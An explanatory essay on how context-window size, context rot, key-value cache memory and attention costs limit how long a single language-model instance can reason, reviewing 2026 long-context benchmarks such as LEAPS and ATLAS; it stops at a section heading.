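# Context and memory limits on how long one AI instance can think productively

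## How a language model holds a line of thought

A large language model is a program that continues text, producing its answer to a question one small piece at a time. The systems that AI companies now sell for programming, mathematics and research get much of their power from writing out long intermediate reasoning before they reply. This reasoning stays in the model's context, which is all the text the model can draw on when it produces the next piece. The context has a maximum size, called the context window, and work on a hard research problem can easily produce more reasoning than the window can hold.

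These pieces are called tokens, and each can be a single character, a short word or a fragment of a long one. Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates 100 tokens with about 60 to 80 English words, so three quarters of a word per token is a fair rule of thumb. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) puts the first Harry Potter book at about 100,000 tokens and the full US tax code at roughly 3 million.

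### One token at a time

The model itself is a very large set of numbers, its weights. Training sets them, and they normally stay as they are while the model works. Suppose the context holds n tokens, x₁ to xₙ. The model uses its weights, θ, to compute a probability for every token that could come next:

p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ; θ)

The software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the context and repeats the whole calculation with n + 1 tokens. A ten-page argument takes about four thousand rounds.

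What lets a late round make use of an early one is a mechanism called attention, the core of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. For each token in the context the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. For the newest token it also computes a query, q. It compares the query with every key, turns the matches into shares that add up to one, and takes the average of the values in those proportions:

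output = Σ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ is proportional to exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

Here kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i, and d is the length of the key. The model does this many times, across dozens of layers, before it computes the probabilities for the next token. As a result, in the words of the primer *Context Engineering*, "every token in the context can influence every subsequent prediction." If the model wrote "so n must be even" at step 40, the calculation at step 4,000 can still use it.

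The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. The cache grows with every token in context.

Where, then, does a line of thought live? The weights hold what training put there, and they are the same for every user and every task. The cache follows entirely from the weights and the tokens, so anyone who has both can rebuild it. That leaves the tokens. Clear them and the cache goes too, and the model is back where it was before it read the first word of the problem. A model that has spent six hours establishing that some approach to a proof cannot work, and then loses its context, is no better off than one that never tried, unless it wrote the finding down somewhere outside the window. (A developer can later train on the record of a run, and so move something from it into the weights. That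 makes a new model, and it does nothing for the run in progress.)

Sandlund notes that many current models mix ordinary attention with layers that use fewer computing resources. Some of these layers keep a running state instead of an entry for each token. This mix makes long contexts more practical, but the running state is also lost when the run ends.

Since the weights stay fixed, a company can run thousands of copies of one model at the same time. Each running copy with its own context is an instance. Two instances of the same model share everything they got from training, but one can use what the other has worked out since then only if the other's text is added to its context.

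### What has to fit in the window

The context window has to hold far more than the user's question. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page for developers using its Claude models, counts the standing instructions, all messages so far, images, documents, descriptions of the available tools, and every result those tools return. It also counts the model's output, including the reasoning it produces before answering. An instance that runs a program and gets back 30,000 tokens of error messages has 30,000 fewer tokens left for thinking.

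On older Claude models, Anthropic by default removes the reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation and keeps only the visible replies. This saves space in the context window, but leaves the model with its earlier conclusions and not the steps that led to them. On recent models, the reasoning stays by default and takes up space like any other text.

Many models also have a cap on the length of a single output. Anthropic sets it at 128,000 tokens per request for models with a million-token window. This is a softer limit than the window, because the next request can carry the whole history forward and continue from there, and filling the window takes at least eight full-length outputs. Google has almost removed the cap on one model. Its earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro could output up to 65,536 tokens in a window of 1,048,576 (Google Cloud, *Gemini 2.5 Pro*). For Gemini 4 Argon, announced on 30 September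 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*), Google raised the output limit from 64,000 tokens to a million (Kumari, 2026, *From coding to cyber defence*). The window did not grow. *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the model's general release, gives the maximum output as 1,048,576 tokens and adds that input, reasoning and output all share one window of a million. Argon can therefore think for much longer without a break, but it still runs out of room at the same point as before.

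The model relies on an ordinary program, called the harness, which passes the model's requests to its tools, adds the results to the context, and decides what to do when space runs short. With most models, the harness also has to track how many tokens are left. Among the Claude models, only two older ones, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, automatically receive a running count.

A harness can carry work past the end of a context window in a few ways, and Anthropic's September 2025 guide, *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, describes the main ones. Compaction replaces the history with a shorter summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the model writes this summary itself, keeping design decisions and unresolved bugs and dropping redundant tool results. It then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. A lighter form of compaction deletes only old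 tool results.

External memory consists of notes or files outside the context window that an instance can write to and read back later. In Anthropic's example, Claude keeps maps, tallies and combat notes while playing the video game Pokémon. After its context is reset, it reads them and continues a training session that lasts for hours.

An instance, called the orchestrator, can also give part of a job to a subagent, which is another instance that usually starts with an empty context. The subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens searching and reading, but it often returns a report of only 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. Only the report takes up space in the orchestrator's context window.

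All of these save space by leaving something out, which requires guessing what will matter later. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can lose details "whose importance only becomes apparent later." This seems especially worrying for research, where a failed attempt sometimes contains the idea that a later one needs.

### From a thousand tokens to a million

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a context window of 1,024 tokens, or about two and a half pages. Sandlund recounts that the limit then doubled with each generation through GPT-4, reaching about 8,000 tokens in early 2023. Later that year, GPT-4 Turbo raised it to roughly 100,000.

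By 2026, leading models typically have a context window of about a million tokens. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for the company's flagship model, of which at most 922,000 may be input and 128,000 output. Anthropic lists a million tokens for its current Fable, Mythos, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. A million tokens is about 2,500 pages, based on Anthropic's estimate that 200,000 tokens is about 500 pages.

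From GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra, the context window grew about a thousandfold in seven years, or ten doublings. *The Cognitive Divergence* (Eliav, 2026), a preprint without peer review, fits an exponential to windows from 2017 to 2026 and gets a doubling time of about 14 months. Its endpoints, 512 tokens for the original transformer and 2 million for xAI's Grok 4.20, imply a doubling about every nine months, which suggests that a smooth exponential fits the history poorly. Much of the growth came in jumps, which makes it hard to extrapolate, and Google's window has stayed at a million tokens from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon. According to Sandlund's survey, some developers claim windows of 10 million tokens and one has claimed 100 million, but a model may not be able to use such a long window well.

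### Ceiling, quality and cost

A model searching for a proof might try an approach, find a gap in it, and try another. If each attempt adds 5,000 tokens to the context, 200 attempts fill a million-token window. GPT-4's window would have held one attempt, and GPT-2's less than one.

This is the hard limit, and what happens there depends on the software. If the input alone is too long, Anthropic rejects the request with an error. If a recent model reaches the limit partway through an output, the output stops there. Chat products may instead drop the oldest messages to make room for new ones. In our proof search, that would remove attempt 1 and quite possibly the statement of the problem. Product details can also lower the limit. GPT-6 Astra accepts at most 922,000 tokens of input, so the search could begin its 185th attempt but not its 186th.

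The quality of the work may start to fall well before the context window is full. Anthropic uses "context rot" to mean a model's declining ability to recall what is in its context accurately as the context grows, and says the effect appears in all models, though more gently in some. It offers two reasons. First, n tokens form n² pairs, which stretches the model's capacity to capture the relationships between them. Second, training data contains many more short texts than long ones, so the model has had less practice with connections across long distances. These explanations come from a developer's guide and are not measurements of how much worse a proof search gets by its 150th attempt. They do make a gradual decline with no obvious threshold plausible. The search might begin to repeat failed approaches, or overlook a useful lemma from attempt 12, while most of the window is still empty.

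With ordinary attention, each new token attends to all the tokens before it, so later attempts take more computation than early ones, even when they are neither longer nor better. Customers pay for some of this extra computation. When a prompt to GPT-6 Astra passes 272,000 tokens, OpenAI charges double for input and one and a half times as much for output on the full request. If each attempt is one request, our proof search crosses that line at its 56th attempt. Anthropic bills long requests at its standard rates on all its million-token models except Haiku 5.5, so a price list is an unreliable guide to how much computation a request takes. Caching makes it cheaper to send the same history again but doesn't reduce the room that history takes up in the context window.

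The limit on context length, the loss of quality in long contexts and the compute required are separate problems, and a remedy for one can leave the others unchanged or make them worse. A larger window raises the limit, but if the model recalls no better over long distances, the extra room mostly allows a longer stretch of poor work that uses a lot of compute. A more efficient form of attention reduces the compute but may not improve quality. Compaction helps with all three problems but loses information.

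### One after another, or all at once

If the proof search gets the same 200 attempts but no instance may make more than 20, each instance needs only 100,000 tokens of context for its attempts. There are two quite different ways to arrange this.

The ten instances can work in succession, each starting from the previous one's note. On the final attempt, the last instance's context contains its own 19 earlier attempts in full and whatever the note preserved of the other 180. This takes about as long as one instance making all 200 attempts, perhaps somewhat less if the model runs faster with a short context. Compaction is much the same, since the model continues with only the summary.

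All ten instances can instead run in parallel, which finishes the search in about a tenth of the time. But unless the harness passes messages between them, no instance learns anything from the 180 attempts the others are making, and several may well try the same failing approach. Someone also has to combine the results. If each report is 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, an orchestrator could read all ten using fewer tokens than four more attempts would take.

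People tend to use "many agents" and "subagent" both for instances that work in parallel and for successors that continue one another's work. Sandlund trained a small model to read long documents through instances limited to 8,000 tokens each, and his system uses both arrangements. To count items in a document, an instance splits its range in half and gives each half to a subagent, which does the same until the pieces are small enough to read. All the pieces can then be read at the same time. To follow a variable whose value changes through the text, an instance reads one slice, updates the running value and starts a subagent on the rest, which does the same. These subagents work one after another, so adding more would not produce the answer any sooner. Most research mixes work that resembles following the variable, such as a proof in which each lemma depends on the one before, with work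 that resembles counting, such as a search through unrelated approaches.

Anyone with a fixed amount of computing power for a research problem can give it to a few instances that each think for a long time with their full history in context, or divide it among many short-lived instances. Short-lived instances can work in sequence, in parallel, or in some mix of the two. The better choice depends on how quickly quality falls and computation grows as contexts get longer, and on how much information is lost each time one instance hands work to another.

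## What a longer context costs in memory, time and money

Anyone who knows a few of a model's dimensions can work out how much memory its key-value cache needs. In every layer, attention runs in several heads side by side. Each key-value head stores its own key and value for every token, and the head dimension is the length of each. This gives

cache size = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

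where the 2 counts the key and the value. A large model of a common design might have 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number. Each token then adds

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

or about 0.33 MB. A token of English is about four characters, so the cache takes up roughly 80,000 times as much space as the text. It reaches 33 GB at 100,000 tokens and 328 GB at a million. An H100, the Nvidia chip on which many providers run their models, has 80 GB of memory. One instance with a full window would need more than four of them for its cache alone.

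This memory is expensive mainly because the provider could use it to serve other conversations. To produce a token, the chips have to fetch the model's weights from memory, which takes about as long for one conversation as for fifty. Providers therefore generate tokens for many conversations in the same step and split the cost among them. But each conversation needs its own cache, which the chips also have to read. Suppose the example model has 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each and runs on eight H100s. The weights take 140 GB of the 640 GB available. The remaining 500 GB can hold the caches for 95 conversations of 16,000 tokens each, or for five of 256,000.

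### How much computation a reset saves

Token number t compares its query with t keys, including its own. Writing T tokens in one context therefore takes

1 + 2 + … + T ≈ T²/2

comparisons per attention head. If the harness clears the context every C tokens, there are T/C stretches with C²/2 comparisons each, which comes to T×C/2. For a million tokens of reasoning, that is 500 billion comparisons in a single context and 5 billion with a reset every 10,000 tokens, a hundredfold difference. The saving is the same whether the hundred short instances run one after another or all at once. Sandlund's document reader benefits in the same way, since its computation grows only in proportion to the length of the document.

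Each new instance needs a note from the previous one to continue the work, and these notes add comparisons. If each instance reads a 2,000-token note, works for 10,000 tokens and writes a 2,000-token note for the next one, its context ends at 14,000 tokens. That takes 98 million comparisons per instance, or 9.8 billion for a hundred instances. The notes reduce the advantage of splitting the work from a hundredfold to about 51-fold.

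Attention is only part of the computation. Every token also passes through the model's weights, which takes the same amount of arithmetic at any position. If the example model has 64 query heads (several can share one key-value head), attention takes more arithmetic per new token than everything else once the context passes about 53,000 tokens. The total difference is therefore large but far less than a hundredfold. A million tokens in one context take between nine and ten times as much arithmetic as the same million with resets, or about six and a half times as much once the notes are included.

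### What long contexts cost to serve

Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, measured the effect on three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They ran each model on the fewest H100 chips that could hold it and a cache of the longest length tested, which was eight chips for Qwen 3 Coder Next and sixteen each for GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. For each window size, they drew request lengths at random up to that size and had every request generate 1,024 tokens. They then varied the number of simultaneous requests to find the highest total output per second, and converted it into dollars at a rental price of $3.85 per chip per hour.

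Each generated token cost 3.6 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token window for GLM, 5.6 times as much for Kimi and 7 times as much for Qwen. Repeated measurements varied by at most 2%.

Because the request lengths were random, the average request filled only about half the window, so these ratios understate the cost of the last tokens in a full window. They also exclude reading the input. The researchers cut all their requests from one text and let the software reuse its cache, which probably removed much of the competition for memory that separate conversations would create. If so, the penalty in ordinary service is higher.

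### A million tokens in hours

At 100 tokens per second, an instance writes a million tokens in about 2.8 hours, so in a day it would fill a million-token window more than eight times. With a reset every 10,000 tokens, each instance lasts 100 seconds, and a hundred of them running in parallel would write a million tokens in that time.

Tool results use up the window without taking any writing time. At 100 tokens per second, an instance that fills half of a million-token window with tool results writes for only 1.4 hours, plus however long it waits for the tools. Generation can also slow down as the context grows. Belcak and colleagues found that the time per token roughly doubled for several models over the lengths they tested, running one request at a time on a DGX Spark, a small Nvidia computer. An instance that started at 100 tokens per second and slowed steadily to 50 would need about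 4.2 hours to write a million tokens, and it would get no more thinking done in the extra time.

### Paying to read the same history again

Whenever a model calls a tool, the harness sends back the result with the entire history. Without caching, the provider would recompute the keys and values for all of it. Providers therefore cache the keys and values between requests and charge less for the text they cover. For the two closed models in Belcak and colleagues' main experiments, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the discount is 90%.

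Rereading the history still accounted for half of the cost when Opus 4.5 worked on 500 programming tasks with the full history in context. The model wrote 4.4 million tokens, read 20 million new ones and reread 420 million from the cache. At list prices, the writing cost $110, the new input $100 and the cached input $210.

In all but the first layer, a token's cached key and value depend on the tokens before it, so deleting or rewriting an early passage makes the cache unusable for everything after it. Compaction therefore replaces cached input with new input, which is more expensive. When the harness compacted Opus 4.5's history at 18,000 tokens, the bill fell from $420 to $296 with no loss of accuracy. With compaction at 12,000 tokens, the bill was $313. For GPT-5.6 Sol, whose runs were already shorter, every compaction setting raised the bill, from $168 to between $184 and $203.

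The paper's headline savings on long tasks, from 2.2 to 8.8 times, are estimates of what customers would save if prices followed the cost of serving these models. They assume that closed models have the same fivefold gap between long and short contexts that the three open models show on average. A customer who pays list prices today would save much less, or nothing.

Caching also creates a storage problem for the provider. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, keeps caches for shared beginnings on disk, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The later *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes storing and moving these caches as a growing bottleneck, now that attention takes less computation. The newer model saves only part of the cache and rebuilds the rest approximately from the most recent tokens. DeepSeek calls the resulting loss of performance negligible.

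### Cheaper attention

Caching avoids reprocessing old text, but with ordinary attention each new token still attends to all of it. Sparse attention reduces this work. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) explains that in DeepSeek-V3.2, a small component called an indexer scores every earlier token using much shorter keys, and full attention then covers only the k highest-scoring tokens. The main attention's work over T tokens therefore grows with T×k. The indexer's work still grows with T², but each of its comparisons takes far less computation.

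DeepSeek-V4 adds compression. Some layers merge the cache entries of a few neighbouring tokens into one and attend only to selected merged entries. Others merge many more tokens and attend to every merged entry. For V4-Flash, the smaller version, *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) lists 21 layers that select 512 entries and 20 that merge 128 tokens into one. All layers also keep the latest tokens uncompressed.

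DeepSeek reports that at a million tokens, the larger V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its cache. It also puts V4's cache at about 2% of the size of a conventional design's cache with 8 heads, a dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per value, as in the example above. At that ratio, the example's 328 GB would shrink to under 7 GB.

V4.1-Flash goes further by sharing cache entries between layers and storing them in 4-bit numbers. The part of its cache that grows with the context takes 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than in DeepSeek's first model, so a million tokens fit in 0.9 GB. DeepSeek reports that going from 4,000 to a million tokens of context raises the computation per generated token by only a quarter.

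For a model like this, there is little computational reason to reset the context, though short contexts might still give better work. If the computation per token rises steadily by a quarter over a million-token window, filling the window takes about 12% more computation than if every token took as much as the first. Reading and writing 2,000-token notes every 10,000 tokens would add more than that.

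A layer that uses sparse attention can miss something important. Suppose a lemma from attempt 12 of a proof search becomes important at attempt 150. If the indexer scores the lemma too low, the layer's main attention skips it, even though it is still in the context. Compression can also lose detail, because one merged entry may not preserve the exact symbols of 128 tokens.

Linear attention layers keep a running state of fixed size, so the compute per token stays constant as the text grows. But that state has to hold whatever the model will need from an ever longer text, so developers usually combine these layers with full attention in hybrids. Qwen 3.6 27B and Qwen 3 Coder Next have three layers of Gated DeltaNet, a linear design, for every layer of full attention. Other hybrids limit some layers to a sliding window of recent tokens (1,024 in Gemma 4 31B and 512 in Step 3.7 Flash) and use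 the remaining layers for more distant text. MiniMax M2.7 uses full attention in every layer. If three quarters of the layers in the 80-layer example kept only a fixed state, the cache at a million tokens would fall from 328 GB to about 82 GB, but it would still grow with every token.

In *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, measured how much accuracy a model with 9 billion parameters (another word for weights) lost under several of these designs. Simply alternating full attention with sliding windows lowered its score by 30.35 points at 128,000 tokens on RULER, a set of artificial retrieval and tracking tasks. Using a search to choose which layers kept full attention recovered much of that loss. The better variants still lost up to 5.69 points on RULER and 7.33 on RepoQA, a retrieval test on code. However, Z.ai had converted an existing full-attention model. A model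 trained with efficient attention from the start, as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash was, may lose less.

An efficient design doesn't guarantee a small penalty for length, either. GLM 5.2, which had the lowest ratio in Belcak and colleagues' measurements, uses sparse attention with one indexer for every four layers, according to *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026). But Qwen 3 Coder Next had the highest ratio despite its hybrid layers, probably because it uses only 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token. Short contexts therefore need very little compute, and the remaining full attention makes up a large share of the compute for long ones.

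### Whether a long window makes the model worse at short tasks

Training a model for a long window can also worsen its answers to short questions. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) compared short-window and long-window versions of small open models: Microsoft's Phi-3 (4,000 and 128,000 tokens) and the Allen Institute's OLMo 3 (8,000 and 65,000 tokens). On short exam-style questions, the long-window versions did significantly worse in 20 of the 23 comparisons they tested. In one other comparison, with the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the long-window version did better.

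The long-window versions had also gone through extra training, so the window may not be the cause. To test this, the researchers trained models of 20 million to 750 million parameters on long books, changing only the window and keeping the data and number of tokens fixed. At all four model sizes, scores on short questions peaked at a training window of about 2,000 tokens and then declined. For the largest model, lengthening the window from 512 to 32,000 tokens also raised the training time from 36 GPU-hours to 118.

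One proposed explanation is that a model can predict the next word of a long book by looking up facts earlier in the same book, so training does less to store those facts in its weights. The model then has less stored knowledge to use when a question comes without supporting text. Fine-tuning experiments on Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters fit this account. Training with relevant documents improved answers when similar documents were present at test time and worsened them when there were none.

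The decline did not disappear as the models in the controlled experiment grew, so it may well persist in frontier models, but these experiments give no good way to estimate its size there. Frontier models are hundreds of times larger than the biggest model tested. The tested models also saw the same collection of books four times, whereas DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens of text and images. A direct test would require training a second version of a frontier model that differs only in having a shorter context window, which developers have little reason to do.

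If the loss does persist, resetting the context won't undo it, because it is in the weights. An instance that stops after 10,000 tokens has the same gaps in its knowledge as one that fills the whole window. Only a model trained for short contexts would avoid these gaps, but every instance of that model would be limited to a short window.

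## Tests that lengthen the input and hold the task fixed

A model that can answer a question from one page of text should still answer it when that page is among 500 irrelevant ones. Researchers test this by keeping the question and the evidence the same, adding other text, and measuring accuracy at each length. Because the task has not changed, any drop in accuracy is due to the added text or the length itself.

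Many long-context tests do not hold the task fixed as the input grows. In GraphWalks, a test from OpenAI, a model reads a list of connections between points and has to trace routes through them. A longer input means a bigger network, so a model may do worse at 128,000 tokens than at 8,000 because of the length or because the puzzle is harder. Hong, Troynikov and Huber raised this objection in *Context Rot* (2025) and ran experiments that avoid the problem.

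### Why retrieval came to look solved

The best-known test of long contexts is the needle in a haystack. A researcher hides one sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks the model about it. This is probably one of the easiest tasks for a model, because the question usually repeats words from the needle and attention favours keys that match the query. Recent models score close to 100%, which gave the impression that they could use their whole window, but such an easy test is weak evidence of that.

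NoLiMa is a harder needle-in-a-haystack test that avoids shared words between the question and the needle. One of its questions is which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle is a sentence about Yuki living next to the Kiasma museum. Models do much worse on NoLiMa as the text grows. Most of its questions also require outside knowledge, though, such as which city the museum is in.

Hong and colleagues wrote needles that all contain the full answer but differ in how closely they resemble the question in meaning. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and models from the Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 families, at eight input lengths. With short inputs, the better models found even the needles that least resembled the question. As the input grew, accuracy fell fastest on those needles. The researchers work at Chroma, which sells retrieval software that is worth more if long contexts work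 badly, and the models they tested are now old. But groups with no such product have since found the same gap between easy and hard retrieval.

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) ran several older tests on open-weight models. The instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 100% on simple recall at 8,000 tokens and 99.1% at 128,000. On MRCR, where a long conversation contains several similar requests and the model has to reproduce the reply to one of them, its score fell from 91.1% to 62.8%. On GraphWalks it fell from 75.1% to 42.7%. Testing only simple recall would have missed these declines.

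### Where the evidence sits

Earlier studies, reviewed by Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *ATLAS*, found that a model's accuracy can depend on where in the input the evidence lies. A test can isolate this effect by moving the same needle to different positions in the same haystack. Hong and colleagues placed their needles at 11 positions and found no notable difference in accuracy.

That result applies when a single sentence answers the question. Position could well matter more for a proof that depends on one lemma near the start of the context and another in the middle, because the model has to find both and combine them.

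### Similar but wrong passages

Models ignore irrelevant text fairly easily but have more trouble with text that almost answers the question. One question in Chroma's report asked for the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate, and the answer was to write every week. The researchers then added distractors, which were sentences about the best tip from a college professor, the worst advice from the classmate, and advice that the narrator no longer believed in. They deliberately chose an answer that models found easily at all input lengths when there were no distractors. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and these losses grew with the length of the input. Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a wrong one confidently.

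Two Nvidia researchers, Jain and Velingker (2026), found a larger effect in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*. They gave models a list of about 26,000 random strings of letters, roughly 128,000 tokens, and asked for the one run of five neighbouring strings in alphabetical order. With high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.6 found it 97% of the time, GPT-5.4 62% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 43%.

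They then added eight decoys without changing the length of the input. Each decoy is a run of five strings in order except that two of the middle ones are swapped. Together the decoys make up about 0.15% of the list. Accuracy fell to 1% for Opus, 0% for GPT-5.4 and 2% for Gemini.

When the researchers put the same eight decoys next to the correct run instead of scattering them, the three models scored 98%, 70% and 64%. That is one point better than with no decoys at all for Opus, 8 points better for GPT-5.4 and 21 points better for Gemini. So the models can tell a correct run from a near miss. What defeats them is having to do so at nine places spread over a long input. (Clustering may also make the task easier than the original, as Jain and Velingker suspect, because an unusual stretch of nearly sorted strings shows the model where to look.)

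The effect was weaker with words from real documents, in inputs of up to 365,000 tokens. Scattered decoys lowered Opus's score from 61% to 49% and left GPT-5.4's at 36%. Clustering again raised the scores, to 93% for Opus and 68% for GPT-5.4.

Most failures came from models reaching the output limit of 16,000 tokens per answer. Raising the limit to 128,000 tokens increased GPT-5.4's score on the version without decoys from 62% to 92%. Scores on the harder versions also rose with the limit, but always stayed below the score on the version without decoys. Even with the larger limit, GPT-5.4's score fell from 92% to 10% when the strings were shortened so that 60,000 of them fit into the same number of tokens. The number of candidates a model has to check therefore matters as well as the number of tokens.

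For research, near misses seem the most worrying kind of added text, because a long search for a proof fills the context with failed attempts, many of which are right except for one step. If the clustering result carries over, a note that lists these attempts together might be easier for a model to use than a full history with the attempts scattered through it.

### Length with nothing in it

A model could do badly on a long input because it fails to find the evidence, because other text misleads it, or because of the length itself. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of length by testing five open and closed models on mathematics, question answering and programming. Even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information perfectly, their performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as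 the input grew, at lengths well within what the developers claimed to support.

The researchers next replaced the irrelevant text with whitespace, which contains almost nothing that could mislead a model, and performance still fell. It also fell when they masked the added tokens so that attention could reach only the relevant ones. In another version, they placed all the evidence immediately before the question, which rules out distance between the two as the explanation, and found a similar drop.

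The result with masking is surprising because the model then attends to the same tokens as in the short version. Their positions in the sequence presumably still differ, and position also affects a model's output. Masking removes most of the token pairs that Anthropic's guide gives as one cause of context rot, so these experiments better fit its other explanation, the shortage of long texts in training data. If that explanation is right, more training on long inputs should reduce the performance loss, which may already be smaller in newer models than in the five in this study.

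Du and colleagues also tried to remedy this by prompting the model to recite the relevant evidence before solving the problem, which turns a long task into something closer to a short one. On RULER, the set of artificial retrieval and tracking tasks, this improved GPT-4o's results by up to 4%. The gain was small, but GPT-4o was already doing well on these tasks.

If length alone makes a model's work worse, clearing old material from the context can improve the work even when that material wasn't misleading. Otherwise, a harness would only need to remove text that might mislead the model.

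### Keeping track of something that changes

The larger tests of 2026 cover more models and more realistic work, but they are less strict about keeping the task the same. Yen and colleagues, at Princeton University and the trading firm Jane Street, published LEAPS in October. It tests 30 models on inputs from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens, with six tasks for each of two abilities.

The first ability is state tracking. In one task, each of 100 tables has five cups, with three balls under them. The model reads a long series of swaps and then must report where the balls on one table ended up. Other tasks involve the changing files in a code repository or a series of machine learning experiments. A longer input contains more swaps or edits, but the state the model must track stays about the same size. A patient person with pen and paper could solve the cup task at any length.

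The second ability is pattern learning, such as predicting a chess player's next move from their earlier games. Here a longer input contains more examples, so a model that used them well would improve.

Yen and colleagues report the results as z-scores, which give the distance from the average of all models and lengths in standard deviations.

| Model | State tracking, 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | Pattern learning, 8,000 tokens | 128,000 |
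|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 1.45 | 1.28 | 1.59 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.97 | 1.32 | 1.09 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 1.70 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.92 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 1.18 | 0.52 | 1.51 | 1.17 |
| Simple guessing strategies | −0.16 | −0.32 | −0.40 | 0.13 | −0.04 |

All five models get worse at state tracking, and much of the loss comes early. GPT-5.6 Sol loses more than three quarters of its total drop by 32,000 tokens, about 3% of a million-token window. At 512,000 tokens, the leading models are often no better than simple guessing on three of the tasks, including the cups. Pattern learning holds up better, but only Terra scores higher at 128,000 tokens than at the start, even though every model had many more examples to learn from.

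These scores probably understate what a working agent could do. The researchers told the models not to use code, though a short program would track the cups perfectly. They also limited models that reason before answering to about 16,000 tokens of reasoning. One Qwen 3.5 model wrote out each swap and ran out of tokens after swap 817. Raising the limit to 32,000 tokens barely improved the scores of the open models they tried, so the limit doesn't fully explain the errors.

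Another experiment suggests that the models don't follow such a sequence step by step. In a task about buy and sell orders in a market, the researchers listed the orders from last to first. Scores mostly changed by less than three percentage points, although the reversed list would be much harder for someone who updates a running tally.

### Out to a million tokens

ATLAS, which Huang and colleagues at Meituan and Fudan University published in May, uses longer inputs, testing 26 models at eight lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. The controlled tasks cover retrieval, combining scattered facts, and multi-step reasoning. The applied tasks cover question answering, learning from examples, code, and memory of long conversations. The scores below are averages over a range of lengths, with each part of the range weighted by the number of tokens it spans. Inputs longer than 128,000 tokens therefore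 carry nearly nine tenths of the weight in the average up to a million.

| Model | Controlled tasks, up to 128,000 tokens | Up to a million | Applied tasks, up to 128,000 tokens | Up to a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 77.2 | 72.9 | 64.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4 | 78.6 | 65.7 | 56.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.4 | 66.3 | 75.0 | 66.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0 | 58.7 | 64.3 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 82.5 | 56.6 | 65.3 | 53.7 |
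| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.1 | 46.4 | 69.5 | 45.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 43.4 | 16.9 | 45.8 | 9.9 |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 score almost the same up to 128,000 tokens, so testing them only at moderate lengths would miss how differently they decline. Over the full range, GPT-5.2 loses a third of its score on the controlled tasks and GPT-5.5 loses about an eighth.

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash decline gradually, losing between 5 and 15 points on the overall score as the input grows from 128,000 tokens to a million. Other models drop suddenly. Claude Opus 4.5 falls from 66.4 at 128,000 tokens to 54.4 at 256,000, and GLM-4.7 falls from 30.1 to 7.0. But when an input was too long for a model's window, the researchers cut out its middle, and they warn that the sharp drops reflect both real weakness and the missing text. The gradual declines are therefore better evidence of how models perform within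 their windows.

The kind of work matters as much as the model. Scores fall most on retrieval and question answering. When the range extends to a million tokens, GPT-5.2's average falls from 88 to 47 on retrieval and from 75 to 31 on question answering. The question-answering task comes close to the fixed-task design because the researchers mainly vary how many other passages surround the evidence. The same model scores 98 over the full range on learning from examples, where a longer input supplies more helpful examples. Code scores also decline little in most models, perhaps because a question about a program often depends on a few nearby pieces of it.

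Models that reason before answering tend to lose less. Of the 15 reasoning models tested, 11 lost under 25% of their overall score when the range was extended, while the non-reasoning models lost about 20% to 60%. The reasoning models are also generally newer and stronger, so this comparison can't show that reasoning causes their smaller losses.

Newer models seem to handle long contexts better. GPT-5.5 holds up far better than GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 better than Opus 4.5, although missing text may account for some of Opus 4.5's loss. None of these tests includes GPT-6 Astra, but I expect it to lose even less on the tasks where its predecessors improved. The state-tracking results are less encouraging, since GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model than any in ATLAS, still performs worse once the input reaches 32,000 tokens.

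### From supplied text to the model's own reasoning

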